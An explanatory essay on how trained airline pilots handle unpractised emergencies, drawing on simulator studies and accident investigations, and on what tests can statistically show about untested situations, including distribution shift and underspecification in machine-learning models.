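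The researchers call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for false positives, but the result suggests that pilots learn different things from the two kinds of exercise. Watching a stall develop may help them recognise one, while a sudden start gives them practice in responding immediately. An airline that uses only one of these methods may leave a gap in training that its tests do not reveal.

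### What automation leaves to the pilot

Pilots and reactor operators also have little chance to practise in ordinary work. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this gets worse as machines improve. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are usually the rare and difficult cases. The operator spends most of the time watching a system that seldom fails, and must take over when it does.

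Bainbridge argued that operators are badly prepared to take over from an automatic system in an emergency. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly, because recall depends on how often a person has needed it. An operator who has only been watching the process must also first work out its current state, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Because the process is behaving abnormally, the operator needs more skill than usual just when he has less. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

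Bainbridge also doubted that simulators were a complete answer. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. She saw a contradiction in drilling operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover the situation.

Researchers had already found evidence that some skills fade faster than others. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures was much worse.

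Casner and three colleagues looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots in 2014. Their 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 and had nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their handling was still mostly sound. When they flew the arrival by hand without these aids, they strayed off course only once in 48 opportunities.

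The pilots did much worse on tasks that required more thinking. When they had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

The researchers also blocked the simulated speed probes and switched off the system that would have reported the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the false speed until the stall warning sounded. At the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, and only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had solved the problem by the second warning, while the other half set off the warning between four and 13 times.

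Seven of the pilots had said that they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner's team suggested that such exercises may cover only a few familiar faults, which would fit the results of the experiment with unfamiliar versions.

During the session, an experimenter regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds had wandered further from the flight tended to trigger more stall warnings after the speed probes failed. This supports Bainbridge's concern about people who only watch the automation, because pilots can keep some mental skills in use by following what it does. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and less able pilots might let their minds wander more.

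The study also can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks earlier in their careers. Some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. All but three reported substantial early training in it, so lost skill is a reasonable but unproven explanation.

Bainbridge's argument is about the emergencies that still happen despite automation, which people now face with less practice than their predecessors had. It doesn't imply that less automation would be safer overall. Airline accidents became much rarer as automation spread, and a crew that never meets an emergency doesn't need the skill to handle it.

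### A routine for the first moments

If surprise disrupts a pilot's understanding of the situation, pausing before trying to solve the problem might help, and several organisations have proposed short routines for this. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a four-step routine. The pilot takes a deep breath and relaxes, calls out the basic instrument readings, forms a view of what is wrong, then makes and carries out a plan. Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and another 12 did not. Each pilot then flew four scenarios alone in a simulated light aircraft: a wing flap that failed to extend, cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and a speed display that drifted away from the true speed.

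| Average share of criteria met | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis of the fault | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The routine led to better decisions, such as configuring the aircraft for landing at a safe height, but it made the first few seconds worse. In the cargo scenario the nose rose violently, and the pilot had to push it down at once. Five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began to call out readings before they had regained control, although the experimenters had told everyone to fly the aircraft first. The pilots may have been unusually keen to use the routine because they knew it was the point of the experiment.

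The routine did not help anyone find the cause, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved. Those who used the routine still tended to make safer choices afterwards, so it seems that a pilot who has looked carefully at what the aircraft is doing can decide well without a correct diagnosis. Symptom-based procedures depend on the same idea.

How useful the routine would be depends on the time available. On Air France 447, a pause to read out the pitch and altitude would have done little harm, but the Colgan captain's decisive error was his first movement of the controls. Some pilots in the experiment said the routine would suit a fault in cruise better than the situations they had tried it in.

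The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sponsored a similar experiment with a different routine and reported that line pilots collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Landman's team pointed out that the pilots' task was to carry out the routine properly, so the experiment did not test whether their decisions improved. Michael Gillen, who studied startle training in the United States, recommended that training focus on the first 30 seconds after the event, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. He also called for research into whether such training still works after a longer interval.

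### Which explanation has the best support?

The best-supported explanation is that pilots fail to recognise the emergency. Casner's pilots could carry out every response when they knew which one was needed, but did much worse when they had to work that out. Landman's pilots followed a freshly practised procedure less well when they thought they were doing something else. The best evidence that training can help comes from the varied practice, in which pilots repeatedly had to work out what had failed and how the aircraft would behave. These experiments used different designs and different emergencies, so they are unlikely to share a flaw.

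Loss of practice is probably part of the same problem. The 747 pilots were still good at steering the aircraft, but had the most trouble keeping track of the flight and making sense of conflicting instruments. More hand flying alone might therefore do little to prepare pilots for an emergency like Air France 447, where the crew first needed to understand what had gone wrong.

The evidence that bodily startle is a major cause is weaker, although accident reports often mention it. This may be due to the limits of simulator experiments, because researchers cannot ethically make pilots believe that they are about to die. Landman's team acknowledged in the stall-training study that their tests were probably less surprising and stressful than a real emergency. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen, whereas an airline pilot may have flown for years without a serious fault. Real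 emergencies could therefore disrupt performance more than the experiments suggest.

Other features of the experiments could make pilots look worse than they are. Many participants flew alone or with a colleague whom the researchers had told not to offer advice. In an airline cockpit, the other pilot may notice an error and correct it, as the copilot on Air France 447 tried to do. The pilots in both of Landman's experiments in the light aircraft had little experience with that type. The tailwinds that caused the stalls were far stronger than an airliner would normally meet, because a milder wind would have given the pilots time to prevent the stall.

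In 2022, a project for the FAA reviewed the research on unexpected events and made recommendations for researchers and instructors. Simulator studies of this kind cannot provide a failure rate for real flights, because the researchers chose events difficult enough to separate good performance from poor.

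## How often do qualified crews cope with emergencies they never practised?

Estimating what share of qualified crews cope with an emergency they never practised requires counting every crew that faced it, including those who landed safely and attracted no attention. A partial count exists for the fault that began the loss of Air France 447.

### Thirteen other crews who lost their speed readings

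The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which an Airbus A330 or A340 had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Air France and Qatar Airways supplied four cases each, TAM of Brazil and Air Caraïbes Atlantique two each, and Northwest one. The conditions were much like those of flight 447, with all thirteen aircraft in cloud and turbulence between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in twelve cases the flight controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest unbroken period of false readings was three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left-hand display of flight 447.

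All thirteen aircraft stayed within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which an aircraft flies normally. Apart from deliberate descents, they kept within about a thousand feet of their altitude. Yet BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed or carried out the steps of it that pilots must memorise. No crew seems to have switched off the flight directors, promptly replaced the locked thrust with the recommended setting, or tried to set the nose at the prescribed 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the fault correctly, and two of them thought the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

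The pilots concentrated on the flight path and either held the existing attitude or descended. Nine of the events included a stall warning, and five crews deliberately descended after one, in one case by 3,500 feet. Only one of the nine warnings followed a distinct control movement. Turbulence caused the others, at a speed and height where the margin above a stall is small. Flight 447's normal cruising attitude was about 2.5 degrees nose-up, so holding the existing attitude probably disturbed these flights less than the procedure's 5 degrees would have.

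BEA also compared what crews said after seventeen similar events, two of them among the thirteen. Some crews faced so many alarms that they could not decide which procedure to choose. Others were certain the speed readings were wrong, so they concluded that a procedure for doubtful speeds did not apply.

These cases show that crews can survive a fault without using the response they trained for, but the fault required little action from them. The simulation of flight 447 suggests that a crew that did very little was doing roughly the right thing, whether or not they knew why.

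A far more dangerous case, which BEA left out of the thirteen, occurred on 12 November 2003, when ice blocked at least two probes on a TAM A330 at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and at times they moved their sticks simultaneously. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. In later flight tests, in conditions close to those of flight 447, Airbus's pilots found the shaking at about that angle of attack strong enough to deter them from going further. For four minutes, the load on people aboard the TAM aircraft varied between almost twice their normal weight and slightly below zero, which is enough to lift anyone without a seat belt out of their seat. But when the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard.

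The aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet throughout, which was less than on some of the thirteen flights. A steady altitude is therefore poor evidence that a crew was in control.

### How much thirteen survivals can prove

BEA left out the TAM event because it had no report from the crew. It wanted the pilots' own account of each case as well as the recorded data, so the sample could include only events that pilots survived.

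*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, retells a wartime example of this problem. Analysts plotted the bullet holes in military aircraft that had returned from missions, and at first wanted to add armour where the holes were most common. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour should go there instead. The NASA team uses the story to argue that aviation studies its failures and neglects its successes. The story fits the thirteen cases better than it fits that argument, because the thirteen cases, like the returned aircraft, leave out the failures.

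Even a fair sample of thirteen would prove little. Suppose that each event has the same probability p of ending in a crash, and that the events are independent. The probability that n crews in a row survive is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the loss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13, the limit is about 21 per cent, so 13 survivals in a row would be compatible with a crash rate of one in five. Bringing the limit below 5 per cent takes 59 survivals in a row, and bringing it below 1 per cent takes 299.

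The formula cannot be applied to the actual thirteen cases, because a sample that includes only flights that survived will contain no crashes, whatever the true rate. Crashes have to be counted from another source, but this is easy because the loss of an airliner does not go unnoticed. Flight 447 is the only known loss of an A330 or A340 after a failure of this kind in cruise.

Emergencies that crews survived are harder to count. According to the BEA, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise between February 2005 and March 2009 that Airbus could attribute to ice or water in at least two probes. By November 2009, Airbus had found 32 such events between November 2003 and the day of the accident. One crash in about 32 events is a rate of 3 per cent. The same method, adjusted to allow for one loss, gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent for that rate.

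The true crash rate was probably lower, because many events were never reported to Airbus. One airline searched its stored flight data and found fourteen events, but its crews had noticed and reported only four. If reporting was as incomplete elsewhere, the number of crews who coped could be several times larger than on Airbus's list. The great majority of crews coped, but a crash in every few dozen events, or even every few hundred, is still a terrible record for a fault that ice can cause on an ordinary flight.

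### Three emergencies without a procedure that fitted

Unlike crews who lost their speed readings, the crew of United Airlines flight 232 had no procedure for the emergency they met on 19 July 1989. The tail engine of their DC-10 broke apart in cruise, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls (NTSB, 1990). United's head of operations said the airline had not trained the crew for this because it considered total hydraulic failure "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. A safety specialist told the newspaper, in *Fear of Flying*, that design engineers expected such a failure about once in 300 years.

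The captain, Al Haynes, and his crew found they could steer a little with the two remaining engines. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft, and more thrust on both sides raised the nose. Dennis Fitch, a United training instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, they reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, flying too fast and descending too steeply, and the aircraft broke up. The accident killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and one of the 185 survivors died a month later.

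Afterwards, the investigators had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same damaged aircraft in a simulator. Touching down at a chosen point and speed was largely a matter of chance. The investigators concluded that pilots could not usefully train for such a landing, and that the crew had done far better than could reasonably be expected.

Fitch had some preparation, however. He knew about Japan Air Lines flight 123, a Boeing 747 that lost all its hydraulics in 1985, and had tried flying on the throttles alone in a simulator, which his licence did not require. The crew of flight 123 had also steered with the engines, for about half an hour, before their aircraft hit a mountain and 520 people died. Famous rescues are a selected sample too, since people seldom mention that crew as an example of coping, although they faced much the same problem and improvised much the same response.

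The crew of Qantas flight 32 had too many procedures. On 4 November 2010, an engine of their Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after leaving Singapore, and the debris cut wiring and pipes in the wing. Pilots practise engine failures, but this one set off dozens of messages from other systems, many with their own checklist. The aircraft still flew, so the crew had time to work through the messages, which took about 50 minutes. Richard de Crespigny, the captain, later explained that he had stopped trying to follow every failure and asked what still worked. The crew also tested how the aircraft handled at low speed and calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. Nobody was hurt.

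Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of three, because one captain was there to assess de Crespigny and another to supervise the assessment. These checks helped the crew in a way nobody had planned, by giving them two extra experienced pilots.

The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had the least time, about three and a half minutes from bird strike to landing. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The airline's simulator training for a double engine failure started at high altitude, and the airline taught ditching, an emergency landing on water, only in the classroom. The checklist was also written for a failure at high altitude, and the crew completed only about a third of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the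 tail that supplies electricity, well before the checklist told him to, which kept the flight controls in normal law. He landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

In simulator trials, pilots whom the investigators had briefed beforehand reached a runway in eight of 15 usable runs when they turned back at once. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, and did not reach a runway. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. In separate ditching trials, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot, touched down at an angle as shallow as the aircraft's certification had assumed. The others came down at angles much like Sullenberger's. His decision to land on the river was excellent, but his touchdown was about what a well-prepared pilot could manage.

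Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of the Qantas emergency.

| | United 232 | Qantas 32 | US Airways 1549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from failure to landing | 44 minutes | Nearly two hours | Three and a half minutes |
| People working in the cockpit | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Captain's flying hours | About 30,000 | About 15,000 | About 20,000 |
| Deaths | 111 of 296 | 0 of 469 | 0 of 155 |

Time and extra pilots clearly helped the first two crews, but Sullenberger and his first officer had neither. All three captains were very experienced, which probably helped too. Experience alone is not enough, though, since the Birgenair captain who trusted a false airspeed reading had almost 25,000 flying hours.

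These emergencies also differed from most of the accidents in that the hard part was deciding what to do. Sullenberger could hear and feel that the engines had stopped producing thrust, and Haynes could see that the controls did nothing. The Qantas crew had a confusing list of faults, but they could rely on their basic flight instruments. By contrast, the crews on flight 447 and at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening. This fits the simulator experiments, in which pilots had the most trouble recognising the emergency. Three well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an unfamiliar emergency is easier to survive if its most important effect is obvious.

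### Recoveries on ordinary flights

Spectacular rescues are rare, but pilots often deal with smaller problems. In 2013, the FAA and US industry's PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group published figures from safety audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 per cent of flights. Holbrook and colleagues cite the group's finding that crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, and add that crews handled most of these malfunctions smoothly.

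The pilots' union ALPA turned this figure into a striking comparison. From 2007 to 2016, the world's airlines made about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the union calculates that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, use the same data and give the missing assumption, that human error plays a part in 80 per cent of accidents. The calculation is then:

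629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

Holbrook rightly presents the calculation as a "thought experiment". The 80 per cent is the top of a 70 to 80 per cent range that covers military as well as civil flying. Using 70 per cent would raise the result to about 180,000. The 20 per cent comes from the flights that observers happened to join, but the calculation applies it to flights worldwide.

More seriously, the comparison counts every malfunction a crew handled as an accident prevented, although some of these faults would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. The two sides of the ratio also measure different things, because many accidents involving human error happen on flights where nothing had broken. A better measure would be the share of malfunctions that crews mishandled badly enough to cause an accident, but these data do not provide it.

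Both groups had a practical reason to make the comparison. ALPA opposes proposals to put fewer pilots in airline cockpits, and the NASA researchers were responding partly to Uber's argument that air taxis would be safest without pilots. They are right that nobody can judge such proposals by counting only the accidents pilots cause, but the figure of 157,000 does not measure how many they prevent.

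It is even less useful for judging how crews cope with emergencies they never practised. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, pilots regularly manage malfunctions with checklists written for them. In rare cases, no checklist exists or several apply at once, and crews have to rely on their knowledge, skill and experience. The group's examples include Qantas 32 and a DHL cargo aircraft that landed safely after losing its hydraulics over Baghdad in 2003. The group does not estimate how often crews succeed in such cases. The large numbers therefore mainly describe problems that training and procedures already cover.

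Even there, a safe outcome does not always mean a good performance. The observers also recorded unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high to land normally. Crews landed safely from 97 per cent of them. In the other 3 per cent they broke off the landing and climbed away, and 98 per cent of those climbs exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Airline flying has enough margin to absorb many errors of this size, so a count of safe landings overstates how precisely crews fly.

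### Does the licence deserve the credit?

Pilots clearly carry some skills into situations they have never practised. If their competence ended where the certification test ends, most of the crews who lost their speed readings in cruise would have been in serious trouble. The thirteen crews could hold an attitude without a reliable speed reading, and Sullenberger could judge a glide without having rehearsed one from that height.

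The crews who coped and the crews who crashed held the same kinds of qualification, so the licence cannot explain the difference between them. It might explain some of the ability they shared, since an untrained person would probably have lost control of any of these aircraft. To measure how much the licence contributes, researchers would have to give the same unfamiliar emergencies to licensed pilots and to candidates who had narrowly failed, and nobody appears to have done this.

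The training behind the licence deserves more credit than the test. The NTSB credited the teamwork of the US Airways crew, and Haynes said that United's training in cooperation had helped his crew use everyone's ideas. An examiner can confirm that such training has worked on the day of the test, but the test does not create the skill. Some of what helped was not part of any licence, such as Fitch's experiments with the throttles, the two additional captains on the Qantas flight, and the three commanders' decades of flying. The aircraft also deserve some credit, because an A330 that stays near its altitude when left alone gives a confused crew time before they have to act.

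A licence is also more useful for judging pilots as a group than for judging a particular crew. An airline that knew only that its pilots were licensed could reasonably have expected most of them to survive a loss of speed readings in cruise. But it could not have predicted from the licence which crew would pull the nose up and hold it there, because every crew was licensed.

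## What can a test show about situations it does not contain?

An airline uses a pilot's simulator results from one set of situations to predict what the pilot will do in another. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that a test can put a limit on the overall failure rate if most of the new situations resemble the tested ones. But without further knowledge, the test supports no conclusion about the situations it left out.

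### A limit on the overall failure rate

Let P be the distribution of situations in the test, meaning how often each one occurs there, and let Q be their distribution in operation. The total variation distance measures how different P and Q are. To find it, compare the probability of every possible group of situations A under P and under Q, and take the largest difference:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

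The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common.

One of these groups contains all the situations in which the system fails. Its probability under P is the failure rate in the test, and its probability under Q is the failure rate in operation. These rates cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any group, so:

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + TV(P, Q)

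This assumes that the system acts the same way in a given situation whether or not anyone is testing it. For the Colgan captain, that is true only if having no warning counts as part of the situation.

Suppose a system passes all 300 trials in a test that closely represents ordinary operation. By the zero-failure formula applied earlier to the thirteen crews, this supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent. Suppose also that 2 per cent of real operation takes place in conditions the test never included, and the rest is like the test. The distance is then 2 per cent, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

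An airline with 100,000 flights a year would meet the new conditions on 2,000 of them. The system might fail on all 2,000 or on none, and the 300 trials give no reason to think either more likely. Another 2,700 successful trials of the same kind would reduce the 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent but would not change the 2 per cent. A test can therefore be good evidence about the average flight without being any evidence about a particular emergency.

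Much the same happens if a test includes a condition only rarely. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 random trips include no snow. A car that always fails in snow and a car that never does would then produce identical results. It would take about 3,000 random trips to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one snowy trip. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but this part of it needs only elementary probability. Testers can avoid the problem by deliberately choosing snowy trips, provided they know that snow matters.

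### Estimating how much is still unseen

The worked example assumed that 2 per cent of operation was new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate such a share from past observations while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

Imagine an airline that has sorted 200 incident reports into types:

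| Times each type appears | Number of types | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 200 |

The Good–Turing estimate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6 per cent. If a report picked at random from the 200 had arrived last, it would have been the first of its type only if it was one of the 12 without a match. If the next report is like the previous ones, it has about the same chance of being a new type.

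If the airline's simulator sessions covered all 37 types, about 6 per cent of future incidents would still be outside them. The estimate does not show what those incidents will be or whether crews will cope. It also depends on how finely the airline sorts its reports. If every loss of speed readings counts as one type, Air France 447 was not a new type of incident, but if take-off and cruise are separate types, it was outside the pilots' simulator exercise. The estimate also assumes that the reports are a fair sample of what happens, which is doubtful when crews leave many events unreported, as some did with losses of speed readings.

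The method fails when conditions change, because it assumes that the next incident will arise under the same conditions as the earlier ones. If the airline replaces its fleet with a new model, the estimate on the day of delivery is still 6 per cent, because all the data come from the old aircraft. Records of earlier 737s could not have included an MCAS failure, however many years they covered, because those aircraft did not have MCAS.

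### Learning in one domain and working in another

Total variation distance is also hard to use in practice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues pointed out in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) that nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample without knowing something about the form of the distributions. It also counts differences that don't affect performance. Ben-David and colleagues studied classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, may learn from one group's email and then have to work for a new user. If the new user's email differs only in ways the filter ignores, the filter should work just as well.

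Ben-David and colleagues therefore used a narrower distance, d, based on the family of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Take two classifiers from the family and measure how often they disagree on the old users' email and on the new user's. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates that any pair in the family produces. Engineers can estimate it without knowing which messages are spam, roughly by training another classifier to tell the two sets of email apart. If it does badly, the sets are close. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the result is:

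error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The extra assumption is that the last term, λ, is small. λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two sets of email, so a small λ means that one rule works for both. If λ is large, perhaps because the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marked as spam, learning from the old users can't produce a good filter, however similar the messages look. Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new domain, which are usually unavailable.

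The theorem is about classifiers, but pilots can face a similar problem. Air France pilots had practised a response to stall warnings at take-off that could not work at cruising altitude. A rule that accounted for altitude could have worked in both situations, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on what kinds of rule the pilot has learned.

Estimating d also requires a sample from the new domain. An engineer can collect a new user's email before switching on the filter, but nobody can collect examples of an unforeseen emergency.

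### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Even a test that represents operation perfectly may be far too short. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that such a strict requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

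In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the average to 114 years.

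Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate as programmers fix the faults they find during testing. In one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before the software met the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run tests faster than real time, which helps if the software receives an input only once a day or once a month, but a flight-control system receives about ten a second.

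Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude if software has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of successful testing. Fixing faults does not change this much, because the remaining ones cause errors so rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

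The same formula would give a pilot with 11,000 accident-free hours only even odds of flying another 11,000 without an accident. The records of other airline pilots justify more confidence than that, because they show that accidents are far rarer. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument for software in principle, but they found no way to measure whether a new program is similar enough to earlier ones to be judged by their records.

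According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two systems can also get the same test score and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated this for several kinds of machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies all scored close to 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

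When the researchers heavily pixelated the test pictures, the average score fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times larger than on the original pictures. A copy's standard score barely predicted how well it did on the altered pictures compared with the other copies.

A simulated epidemic illustrates the reason. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 20. Nobody could tell the two apart from the early figures, but in the standard model about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 53 per cent at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when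 many different solutions satisfy it equally well, in which case arbitrary choices determine which solution it produces.

They found similar differences in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the larger variation was unlikely to be due to chance. Casner's 747 pilots also varied more in their responses to unfamiliar versions of an emergency.

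These models are now old, and later research qualifies the finding. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of image classifiers and found that those with higher scores on the familiar test usually scored higher on the unfamiliar one too. This is compatible with the result of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared copies with nearly equal test scores. An ordinary test can distinguish good models from poor ones, but it may not show which of several good models will do best in unfamiliar situations.

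A strong correlation also doesn't mean that performance holds up. D'Amour's group tested both ResNet-50 and a larger, more accurate model, which scored 86.2 per cent on the standard test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the larger model scored 52.0 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 25.9 per cent. The larger model still did better, but both did far worse than on the standard test.

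Even the ranking of models may not hold after a shift. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for the classification of tissue samples. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make models with better test scores do worse after the shift.

Small language models are a more extreme example of underspecification. To turn "the pilot can land" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules give "can the pilot land?" The rules differ on "the pilot who can land is tired", where only moving the main clause's "is" gives a correct question. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training runs with 80 different seeds. With some mixtures of training data, the models clustered near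 0 or 100 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, so an average score would have described hardly any of them. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that in some runs, accuracy on such sentences kept swinging during training while performance on the familiar kind stayed stable.

Larger models may vary less from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and ordinary tests also cover rare cases least. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, still found outliers among fifty training runs, though their largest models had only 410 million parameters,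 far fewer than today's leading systems. The 2020 experiments show that models with equal scores can behave differently, but not how large the differences are in current systems.

### What justifies a prediction beyond the test?

Engineers often make sound predictions about untested conditions because they know how the thing works. A beam that has held ten tonnes will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such arguments need continuity, meaning that a small change in conditions has a small effect, and some identifiable stress that makes failure more likely. Software usually lacks both, since it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. Predictions are easier to justify when a design is simple or differs only slightly from a trusted one. A mathematical proof can cover untested cases, but it applies to a formal description of the system and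 its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

Knowing the mechanism can also resolve the ambiguity in the epidemic example. Studies of patients show how long people remain infectious, which rules out many of the solutions that fit the early figures. Dunn's proposed instruction to reactor operators relied on the physics of boiling, which is the same for every leak. But such knowledge has limits too. BEA's simulation of flight 447, for example, was reliable only within the range of the flight tests it was based on.

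A prediction is also reasonable if the cause of success in the test will still be present in the new situation. A pilot who recognises unreliable airspeed by comparing the speed with the aircraft's attitude and thrust can do the same in cruise. A pilot who relies on the instructor's announcement would also pass a briefed exercise but would not recognise the problem in cruise, so the examiner has to remove the announcement to tell the two pilots apart.

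Researchers can do this more thoroughly with software by making a helpful cue misleading. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports such a test of text classifiers that could use an irrelevant cue, the presence of a particular actor, to guess the answer. The researchers compared standard training with a method that looks for patterns that hold across several training environments:

| Accuracy | Standard training | Training across environments |
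|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue points to the right answer | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Standard training has the higher simple average across the three rows, at 73.4 per cent compared with 70.4 for the other method. But its accuracy varies by almost 30 points depending on the cue, while the other method's varies by less than six. The classifier with the lower average is therefore the better choice if the cue is expected to change.

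Finding such cues usually takes human judgement. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how a model will perform after a shift, and found that they failed when groups in the data carried strong misleading correlations.

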